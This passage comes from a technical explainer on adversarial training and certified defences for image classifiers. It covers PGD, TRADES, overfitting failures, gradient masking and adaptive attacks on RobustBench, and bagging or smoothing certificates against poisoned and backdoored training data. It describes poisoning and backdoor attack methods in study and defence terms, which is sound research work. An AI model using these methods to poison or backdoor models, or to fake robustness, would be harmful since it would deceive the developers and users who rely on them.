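where x′ is the altered image and Π is the projection. Take a pixel with an original value of 100, which may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, where it stays.

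Step 5 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which altered images give the highest loss. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds its exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

They also tested whether PGD gets close to the true maximum. For each of several images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better. The test is good evidence about typical maxima, but they acknowledge that it can't rule out rare, isolated ones.

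The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training.

### A linear example

In a linear classifier, the worst change has an exact formula. Suppose the classifier computes w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs, and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the sum multiplied by the correct label y, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The worst l-infinity change, as in the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction. The margin then falls to

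y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the weights.

Let w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.2) and y = +1. The margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the l1 norm of w is 3. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker changes x to (0.4, 0.3), and the margin falls to 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, x becomes (0.2, 0.5), the margin falls to −0.1, and the answer is wrong.

Adversarial training of this classifier is equivalent to ordinary training on the reduced margin, so it favours weights that produce a large margin with a small l1 norm. For example, the weights (2, 0) give a margin of 1.0, which falls only to 0.4 with a budget of 0.3. These weights are more robust because they do not use the second input, but this lowers clean accuracy if that input helps to classify other examples.

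### TRADES

Developers may want to control how much clean accuracy they give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) starts by splitting a model's error under the best possible attack into two parts: natural error, where the model misclassifies the unaltered input, and boundary error, where it classifies the unaltered input correctly but the attacker can push that input across a decision boundary.

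Their method, TRADES, has a loss with one term for each:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D( p(x), p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the network's probabilities for the input x, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The correct label appears only in the first term, so the second term penalises the network for changing its answer within the budget whether or not that answer is right. A larger β gives more weight to stability and less to clean accuracy.

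Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with points on a line whose correct label switches at intervals of ε. A classifier that labels all points correctly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of one with the other label, so an attacker can always change the answer. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half of the points, but no attack can increase its error. A small β favours the first classifier and a large β the second. The example shows that a trade-off can exist. It doesn't show that image classification must have one, because photographs of different objects normally differ by far more than a few brightness levels.

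*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss in several training methods as the clean loss plus β times the amount by which the attacked loss exceeds the clean loss. Ordinary training has β = 0, the original half-and-half mix of Goodfellow and colleagues has β = 1/2, and PGD training has β = 1. TRADES replaces the difference in losses with the divergence D.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same attacks on every model, includes models trained with TRADES and with PGD. On CIFAR-10, with networks of the same architecture, the TRADES model has a robust accuracy of 53.1% and a clean accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 44.0% and 87.1% for the PGD model of Mądry and colleagues. The gain in robustness is much larger than the drop in clean accuracy, although the two training runs may differ in more than the loss function.

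### The cost in compute

Each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update needs one more of each. With K attack steps, a batch takes K + 1 forward and backward passes, compared with one of each in ordinary training. Seven-step PGD takes about 8 times as much compute as ordinary training, and ten-step PGD takes about 11 times as much.

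Two common methods reduce this computation. "Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass, then updates the images and the weights at the same time. It repeats this several times on the same batch and makes fewer passes over the dataset to compensate. Single-step training uses K = 1, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

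*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. All the runs below used the same techniques for speeding up training and were tested against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step from the unaltered image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
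| Single step of size 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Single step of size 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training, 8 repeats per batch | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that single-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. In their table, it takes much less compute than seven-step PGD but is 4.6 percentage points less robust. A more serious problem is that the two models with zero robust accuracy have the highest clean accuracy in the table.

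### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack used in training. According to *SORA* (2026), this happens mostly, but not only, in single-step training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in a single-step run on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass over the training data). When Pan repeated the training and saved checkpoints more often, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a weak three-step version of PGD rose to 86%. Someone who checked the model only with clean images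 and weak attacks would have concluded that it was improving.

A single-step attack relies on the loss being almost linear within the budget. If the network learns a loss surface that bends sharply near each image, the single step can miss harmful changes that a multi-step attack still finds. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that a random start helps because it makes the final change smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. This also explains why a random start has limited benefit. With a budget of 16/255, single-step training with a random start reached 22.2% accuracy under PGD, while ten-step training reached 30.7%.

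Other fast methods have similar limits. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the robust accuracy of "free" training on CIFAR-10 fell from 40.2% at the smallest of four budgets to 28.0% at the next and 0.0% at the two largest. N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds more noise, declined more gradually, from 44.4% to 6.8%.

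*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, because the network learns to recognise the pattern that the training attack leaves in an image, much as a backdoored network recognises its trigger. Pan asks why training doesn't undo the damage. When he moved the weights in a straight line from a robust version of the network to a collapsed one, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Since the loss hardly changes in this direction, its gradient barely pushes the weights back. The two explanations are compatible because they concern different stages of the failure.

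The robust version in this experiment was a running average of the weights, which changes slowly and stayed robust throughout the collapse. To prevent collapse, Pan tests the network with ten-step PGD after each epoch and resets the weights to this average if accuracy drops sharply. He combined this with a stronger single-step method that collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the resets. With the resets, none of four runs collapsed, but that is a small number of runs, and this remedy still depends on a multi-step attack to detect the problem.

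The training log of a collapsed run can accurately record an attack on every batch. The claim that the developer used adversarial training would then be correct, although the finished model has almost no robustness.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a problem that develops more slowly, called robust overfitting, in which the network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a typical case, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Its robust accuracy on test images jumped after epoch 100, when training first switched to smaller weight updates, and then declined as training continued.

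In robust overfitting, the attack used in training succeeds more often on new images as training continues. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network fails against stronger attacks even on its training images. Because the last checkpoint may be noticeably less robust than an earlier one, it matters which one the developer releases. Developers can limit the damage by attacking validation images after each epoch and keeping the checkpoint that best resists the attack.

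### Gradient masking and stronger attacks

A defence can also defeat gradient-based attacks without removing the weaknesses they target, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of ten before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who tries larger changes can still fool the system. Networks can also learn gradient masking, and Pan identifies it as the end state of catastrophic overfitting. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the loss almost vanishes, and attacks with few steps make little progress.

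For this reason, a result against a single attack is weak evidence. The usual test is now AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It combines four attacks:

- two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different loss functions
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help

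Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a developer can't get a better result by choosing a poor step size. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that researchers have tried AutoAttack on more than 50 models, and that it lowered almost all of the originally published robust accuracies.

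The PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues has held up fairly well against stronger attacks. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and RobustBench lists 44.0% under AutoAttack. RobustBench also lists four published defences that did not hold up, with clean accuracies of 89–94% but robust accuracies between 0.0% and 1.4%.

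AutoAttack can itself overestimate robustness, because it is a fixed set of attacks that makes no use of how a particular defence works. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. These corrections can be large:

| Defence on RobustBench | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy | Attack that lowered it |
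|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.5% | 7.4% | PGD plus 30 restarts of Square Attack |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.3% | 64.2% | Examples made on the network it builds on |
| MeanSparse, wider version | 75.3% | 73.1% | PGD with an approximate gradient |

MeanSparse is a component added to a trained network. It suppresses small variations in the network's internal values, which also blocks part of the gradient. The adaptive attack replaces MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients, but tests the altered images on the real network.

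This attack changed the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. MeanSparse had looked like the most robust model, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. By April 2026, RobustBench ranked it second, behind a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The MeanSparse researchers had built their model by adding a component to this same network. The component seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points, but when the attack took the component into account, the model scored 0.6 points below the original network. For a second network, an apparent gain of 1.0 point became a loss of 2.1 points.

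Automatic checks can help spot such cases. One check in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. With so few configurations tested, its true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench categories. It subtracts the ordinary model's clean accuracy from the robust model's, so a negative number is a loss of clean accuracy. It uses several reference points, including the best published model and an ordinary model with the same architecture.

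The comparison by architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training:

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap to the same or a similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 |
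| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Adversarial training reduces accuracy much more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, than on CIFAR-10. The mean gaps are larger when the comparison is with the best ordinary model of any architecture, ranging from 7.7 to 29.5 points. Even MeanSparse, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data, is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

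The matched figures are approximate. Bunzel matched 184 robust models with ordinary ones, but 94 of the matches use a related architecture instead of the same one. For example, he compares WideResNet-70-16 with a smaller ordinary network that has a clean accuracy of 95.3%. An ordinary network of the full size might do better, which would make the real accuracy gap larger. Many robust models were also trained on extra data that the ordinary ones didn't have, which hides part of the gap. The ImageNet gap is probably the most reliable, because all of its matches are exact and 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data.

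Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the ordinary model fails on every attacked input, as the one on RobustBench does, and all errors are equally bad. With the average figures above, adversarial training then reduces total errors on CIFAR-10 only if attackers alter more than about 12% of the inputs (7.6 / (7.6 + 53.4)). For CIFAR-100, the threshold is about 35%. In many applications, an error an attacker has chosen is far more harmful than an ordinary one, which lowers these thresholds.

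### Other norms and budgets

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A linear classifier shows why. An l-infinity attack lowers its margin by ε times the l1 norm of the weights, whereas an l2 attack lowers it by ε times their l2 norm. Two such classifiers could have 10,000 inputs and equal margins, but different weights. The first gives every input a weight of 0.01, and the second gives one input a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Both weight vectors have an l2 norm of 1, so the classifiers are equally robust to l2 attacks. But their l1 norms are 100 and 1, so an l-infinity attack lowers the first classifier's margin 100 times as much as the second's.

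Training against l-infinity attacks would therefore favour the second classifier. But that classifier's answer depends on a single pixel, so an attacker who may change one pixel by any amount would find it easier to fool.

Tests on real networks show similar gaps. *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap across norms of 23.5 percentage points for ten CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested attacks that can change only 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, but by any amount. Against the stronger of these attacks, a network trained with an l2 budget kept only about 6–14% accuracy.

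Developers can train against several norms at once, but Wang and colleagues note that improving l-infinity robustness typically reduces l2 robustness. Their method trains a separate copy of the network for each goal and regularly averages the weights of the copies.

Protection also depends on the budget used in training. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks with smaller budgets, accuracy was the same or better, but on MNIST it fell sharply soon after the budget exceeded the training value of 0.3. The training objective covers only changes within the training budget.

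Guarding against changes that are not limited to a small budget is harder still. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained ImageNet classifiers on images partly covered by coloured geometric patterns. The training made the classifiers robust to patterns of a different shape, but not to patterns in new colours.

The benefit also depends on what the attacker knows. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A white-box attack needed changes about 17 times as large to fool the adversarially trained network. Black-box attacks that saw only the predicted category also needed larger changes, but the increase was smaller. Rahmati and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to the flatter boundaries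 that adversarial training produces, which are easier to estimate from a few queries. The white-box result therefore overstates the practical benefit against black-box attackers.

### Larger networks and more data

Adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training, because a boundary that stays away from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the categories. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD on MNIST, the networks learned to give the same answer to every image, although networks of the same size became accurate classifiers with ordinary training.

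More data helps as well. Since the CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 images, developers use generative models to produce millions more. These RobustBench entries show the progress at a budget of 8/255:

| Year | Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
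| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Across the three middle rows, which use the same architecture, robust accuracy rose by 13.6 points and clean accuracy by 8.0, so part of the apparent trade-off between the two came from a lack of data. Training methods and the quality of the synthetic images also improved over these years, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. More data can also partly make up for a smaller network. A PreActResNet-18, which is much smaller than the WideResNet-70-16, reached 58.5% robust accuracy with 100 million synthetic images, slightly more than the larger network reached without any.

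Between 2023 and 2024, six times as many synthetic images and a larger network added only 3.0 points to robust accuracy. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which Bartoldson co-wrote, calls robustness unsolved even on CIFAR-10 and cites the 2024 study as evidence that scaling up existing methods is highly inefficient. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, the 2024 study found that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself, because some attacks within the budget change an image so much that people misclassify it too.

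## Can randomized smoothing protect a model from poisoned training data?

Randomized smoothing can protect a model from poisoned training data, but only if the developer randomizes the training set itself, trains many models on the different versions and has them vote. Noise augmentation alone is not enough. Adding noise at test time does not change the training set, so a smoothing certificate for a poisoned network covers only that network's answers, including any that the poison changed.

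### Poisoning a model that trains on noisy images

Training with noise can protect a model from a poisoning attack that wasn't designed to overcome it. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) first tested an attack designed for networks that train without noise. They changed each pixel value in the ship pictures of the CIFAR-10 training set by at most 0.03 (about 8 brightness levels out of 255) and kept the labels. After ordinary training on this data, accuracy on ships fell from 92.7% to 0.4%. With noise augmentation at σ = 0.25, it fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%.

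They then designed a poison for networks that do train with noise. The attack solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a network with noise on the current poisoned images, and the outer problem is to adjust those images so that the trained network has a smaller average certified radius on other pictures of ships. A vote count has no useful gradient, so the attack uses the network's average probabilities. The victim then trains a new network from scratch on the finished poisoned images.

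The table shows the results for ships at σ = 0.25, averaged over five training runs. MACER is a training method that directly maximises the certified radius. The average radius counts a misclassified image as zero.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
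| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

The smaller radii reflect a real loss of robustness. With noise augmentation, the average l2 change that a PGD attack needed to fool the smoothed classifier fell from 1.75 to 0.13. The certificates remained valid, so an auditor who recomputed them would find no error. Accuracy measured separately for each class would expose the attack, but overall accuracy would fall by only about six points if the other nine classes were unaffected.

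This attacker is powerful, because altering every ship picture means altering a tenth of the training set. In a smaller test, Mehra and colleagues altered 500 bird pictures, 1% of the data, to weaken the certificate of one chosen test image at a time. The average certified radius for five such images fell from 0.63 to 0.26.

### Treating training and prediction as one function

The smoothing theorem makes no assumptions about the function it smooths, so the function doesn't have to be a trained network. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to the whole process of training and prediction:

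f(D, x) = the class that a model trained on the dataset D gives to the input x

g(D, x) = the class c with the highest P(f(D̃, x) = c), where D̃ is a random version of D

A poisoning attack now changes one of the inputs of f, just as an evasion attack does. Each vote requires a separate training run, but the same trained models can vote on every test input.

The certificate means that g gives the same answer for x for every training dataset within the budget of D. Developers who have only the poisoned dataset can still use it, because if the clean dataset is within the budget of the poisoned one, both lead to the same answer. As with evasion certificates, that answer can still be wrong.

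### Adding noise to labels and pixels

**Label noise** protects against an attacker who flips training labels but doesn't change the images. Suppose there are two classes, each training run flips each label with probability 0.3, and class A gets 90% of the votes for a test image. For any one label, 70% of the runs train on the original and 30% on the flipped version. If an attacker flips that label in the dataset, the two shares swap.

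In the worst case for A, all runs with the original label voted for A, and so did two thirds of the runs with the flipped label (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.9). After the attack, A's share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.667, or about 0.77, so A still wins. A second flipped label could reduce A's share to exactly half, so the certificate covers only one flip. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* uses this type of noise and computes certificates for linear regression efficiently, without training a large set of models.

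**Pixel and label noise** can also protect against altered images. Wang and colleagues tested it on handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, with every pixel either black or white. Each pixel and label kept its value with a probability of 0.9. They trained 10,000 small networks on noisy versions of the same 100 digits. For 36% of test images, the answer was correct and an attacker could not change it by altering any two of the 79,284 pixels and labels in the training set and the test image. By comparison, a system that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, and poisoning could not affect it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the approach is feasible in theory but has limited effectiveness.

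**Gaussian noise on the training images** is the method of Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, who designed it for backdoors. The l2 formula for evasion carries over, with the whole training set in place of a single image. If the attacker changes training image i by δᵢ, the answer stays the same as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

All poisoned images share this budget, which is 0.64 when σ = 0.5 and A gets 90% of the vote. An attacker who puts the same trigger on r images uses √r times the trigger's length, so with 100 images the certificate covers only triggers shorter than 0.064.

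Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every model started from pretrained weights and then trained on a small part of the data, which for CIFAR-10 was just 50 images. The trigger had an l2 length of 0.1. These are the results for a trigger that changes one pixel:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images classified correctly by RAB | Triggered images with a correct certified answer |
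|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

The last two columns include only triggered images that fooled an ordinary model, so they are not accuracies over the whole test set. Activation clustering, which removes suspicious training examples but comes with no certificate, correctly classified 64.3% of these images on MNIST and 31.4% on CIFAR-10. A defence with a certificate therefore didn't always protect better in these tests than one without.

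The small budget seriously limits this defence. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the budget for the whole training set is about 0.49 at σ = 0.2, the CIFAR-10 setting. That covers 24 images with a trigger of length 0.1 each.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to labels. Backdoor attackers usually relabel the images that carry the trigger, but RAB adds noise only to pixels. Its certificate compares the poisoned dataset with one that has the same labels and no trigger, so any wrong labels appear in both datasets. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label-flipping attacks can still succeed.

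### Bagging

Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) is an older method for combining models. The developer draws many random samples ("bags") from the training set, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Each bag is drawn with replacement, so it can contain the same example more than once. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging protects against poisoning without added noise.

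If an attacker replaces r of the n training examples, a bag of k examples contains none of the replaced ones with probability

(1 − r/n)^k

If 10 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned and each bag holds 500 examples, the probability that a bag contains no poisoned example is 0.9998⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The attack can therefore influence only about 9.5% of the models. Suppose class A would get 80% of the votes from models trained on clean data. Even if all the affected models switch from A to its rival, A keeps about 70.5% of the votes.

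In general, A still wins if the share of affected bags is less than half of A's lead over the runner-up. In this example the lead is 60 points, so the attacker must affect at least 30% of the bags to change the result, and the certificate covers up to 35 replaced examples. The certificate holds whatever the replacements look like and whether or not their labels are right. It also applies to test inputs with a backdoor trigger. If it covers the number of poisoned examples, the triggered input gets the answer it would have received after clean training. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger number of replaced examples can be certified without assumptions about how the individual models learn.

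Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on MNIST, each on a bag of 100 examples drawn from the 60,000 in the training set. For 91.1% of test images, the models' vote was correct and no attacker could change it by modifying, deleting or inserting 100 training examples. The chance that any of the 10,000 certificates overstates the protection is at most 0.1%, because the method divides the allowed chance of error among all the test images.

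They also compared bagging with pixel and label noise on the 1s and 7s. With 50 poisoned examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% and the noise method had 0%. The noise method's certificates limit how many individual values an attacker may change, and replacing one image and its label can change 785. The comparison therefore shows that noise is a poor defence against attackers who can replace whole examples, but it is weaker evidence about attackers who can make only a few small changes.

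Bag size limits the guarantee. Once half of the bags contain a poisoned example, the attacker could overturn even a unanimous vote. With n training examples and bags of k, this happens at about 0.69 · n/k poisoned examples. For 50,000 examples and bags of 500, no certificate can cover more than 69 poisoned examples. The 500 altered birds in the smaller test by Mehra and colleagues far exceed that limit. Smaller bags raise the limit but give each model less training data.

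Certified accuracy may also be too pessimistic about the test set as a whole. It is based on the worst attack for each test image separately, but a real attacker must choose one set of poisoned examples for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate how many predictions a single attack can change. They also propose choosing the bags with a hash function, which computes a fixed number from each example, to limit how many models any one example can influence.

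### Fixed partitions

Levine and Feizi extended this idea in 2020. In their scheme, a hash function assigns each training example to exactly one of several parts, and the developer trains one model on each part. Inserting or deleting an example therefore affects only one model.

Suppose 51 models vote 36 to 15 for class A. Inserting or deleting ten examples can affect at most ten models. Even if all ten switch from A to the rival class, A still wins by 26 to 25. An eleventh change could reverse the result. Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, and it can affect two models because the new version may fall in a different part, so this vote is safe against only five replacements.

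Unlike bagging's guarantee, this one involves no sampling error, because the 51 models are all the voters rather than a sample from a larger set. But it requires training to be deterministic. If the code picks new random starting weights on every run, a model could change its vote even if its part of the data stayed the same, and the counting argument would fail.

### Combining subsampling with noise

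The certificate for bagging is calculated as if a single poisoned example in a bag gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. This is too pessimistic if the attacker can make only small changes, which noise could partly hide. BagFlip, from 2022, therefore draws bags and randomly flips pixel values and labels in them, as well as pixel values in the test image. Its certificate covers a limited number of poisoned examples with a limited number of changed pixels in each, and optionally a trigger in the test image. However, it counts every changed pixel equally, so slightly changing the brightness of a whole image counts as much as replacing the image.

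Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, extend this approach to other types of noise and attack. The usual proof needs the exact ratio between the likelihoods of each randomized dataset with and without the poison. With bags of k examples there are nᵏ possible draws, and noise makes each of them a spread-out distribution, so this ratio is usually out of reach. Rose and Oprea instead limit how far apart the two distributions can be, using f-divergences:

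D_f(Q‖P) = the average under P of f(q/p)

Here P and Q are the distributions of the randomized data without and with the poison, q/p is the ratio of their likelihoods, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If f(u) = |u − 1|/2, the result is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. "The model votes for A" is an event, so the poison can't lower A's share of the votes by more than this distance.

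For bagging with Gaussian noise, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the probability that a bag contains s poisoned examples, for each s from 0 to k.
2. For each s, limit the distance between the noisy clean bag and the noisy poisoned one. If the attacker can change each image by an l2 length of at most ε, the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1.
3. Average these limits, weighted by the probabilities from step 1.
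4. Find the smallest lead that A could have after a shift of this size. If A is still ahead, issue the certificate.

In the example with 10 poisoned examples out of 50,000, A's share could drop by up to 9.5 points with plain bagging. If we add noise with σ = 0.5 and the attacker can change each image by at most 1, step 2 gives 0.68 for a bag with one poisoned example. The average in step 3 is then about 0.066, so A's share can drop from 80% to no lower than 73.4%. With a limit of 2 per image, step 2 gives 0.95, and most of the benefit is gone. The noise also makes the models less accurate, so A's share might not start at 80%.

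Total variation alone usually gives smaller certificates than necessary. Rose and Oprea mostly use hockey-stick divergences, a family of measures that includes total variation and can give the best certificate possible from the vote shares. With these, their method exactly reproduces BagFlip's certificates and, for replaced examples, those of Jia and colleagues. Their method doesn't cover inserted or deleted examples.

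They trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. On the 1s and 7s, they tested backdoors that change each poisoned training image and the test image by up to 1 in l2 norm. RAB certified nothing useful beyond 0.5% poisoned data, while the combined method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% at 2%. RAB did worse because it trains every model on all the poisoned images, whereas the combined method trains each model on a bag that contains only a few. Even so, always answering "1" would again do slightly better than 45%.

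In the other results, noise was useful only in limited cases. Plain bagging was always more accurate than bagging with noise when there was no poison. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, the certificates for attackers limited to changes of 2 per image were almost the same as for unlimited attackers, as the calculation above suggests. Label noise beat plain bagging only on tasks with two classes. Flipping a label does more harm than blurring some pixels, because only the label tells the model what the image shows. Rose and Oprea write that they don't yet understand the trade-off between drawing smaller bags and adding more noise.

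### What the guarantee costs

The methods differ greatly in how much training they need, as the table shows for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Its last column gives the largest number of replaced examples that a certificate could cover if every model agreed.

| Method | Models | Examples per model | Examples processed in one pass over all models | Replaced examples covered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
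| Ordinary training | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Fixed partition | 51 | about 980 | 50,000 | 12 |
| Bagging | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 69 |
| Gaussian noise on the full dataset | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 million | 0 (small changes only) |

If every model makes the same number of passes over its data, training one model on each part of a partition takes about as much computation in total as training a single model on all the data, and bagging takes about ten times as much. The developer can train the models in parallel, but every prediction requires running all 51 or 1,000 of them.

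For harder tasks, weak models are likely to be the bigger problem. A few hundred examples are enough to train a model to recognise digits, but not to classify CIFAR-10 photographs reliably. Jia and colleagues improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but they had to assume that nobody had poisoned that network. The same assumption applies to the pretrained models in the RAB experiments. In both cases, the certificate covers only the data added in the final stage of training. If the pretrained network learned from images scraped from the web, the certificate does not cover the data most exposed to poisoning.

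In return, the developer gets a proof, which filters for suspicious data can't offer. The trade is worthwhile when small models do the task well and the developer has good reason to believe that only a few dozen examples could be poisoned. The method is a poor fit when the task needs one large model trained on all the data, or when an attacker could control 1% of the data.

### One checkpoint is not the defended model

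All of these defences except the shortcut for linear regression produce a set of models and a rule for counting their votes. A single checkpoint from the set would look like an ordinary, rather inaccurate network trained on little or noisy data. It has no protection of its own, since one poisoned example in its bag could be enough to control it. If a developer trains another network to imitate the vote and deploys it instead to save compute, the certificate doesn't automatically apply to that network.

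An auditor would therefore need every checkpoint, the voting code and a record of which examples each model trained on. For RAB, the auditor would also need the noise that each model adds to its test inputs. Weber and colleagues generate this noise from a hash of the model file, so it stays the same for every query. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNette from around 20% to around 80% at small radii.

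An auditor can't verify the guarantee from the checkpoints alone. An evasion certificate can be recomputed by running the network on noisy inputs, but a poisoning certificate describes how the models would have answered after training on different data, which can't be determined from the finished weights. Running all the checkpoints on a test image would confirm a vote of 36 to 15, but the vote is safe against ten insertions only if each training example went to a single model. If all 51 models had trained on the full dataset, the count could be the same, and one poisoned example could have influenced every vote. For bagging, the bags must also be random, because a developer who drew many sets of bags and kept the one with the most lopsided votes would get certificates that are too large. The property claim, that poisoning can't change the answer, therefore depends on the process claim about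 how the developer divided the data.

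## Can adversarial training protect a model from poisoned training data?

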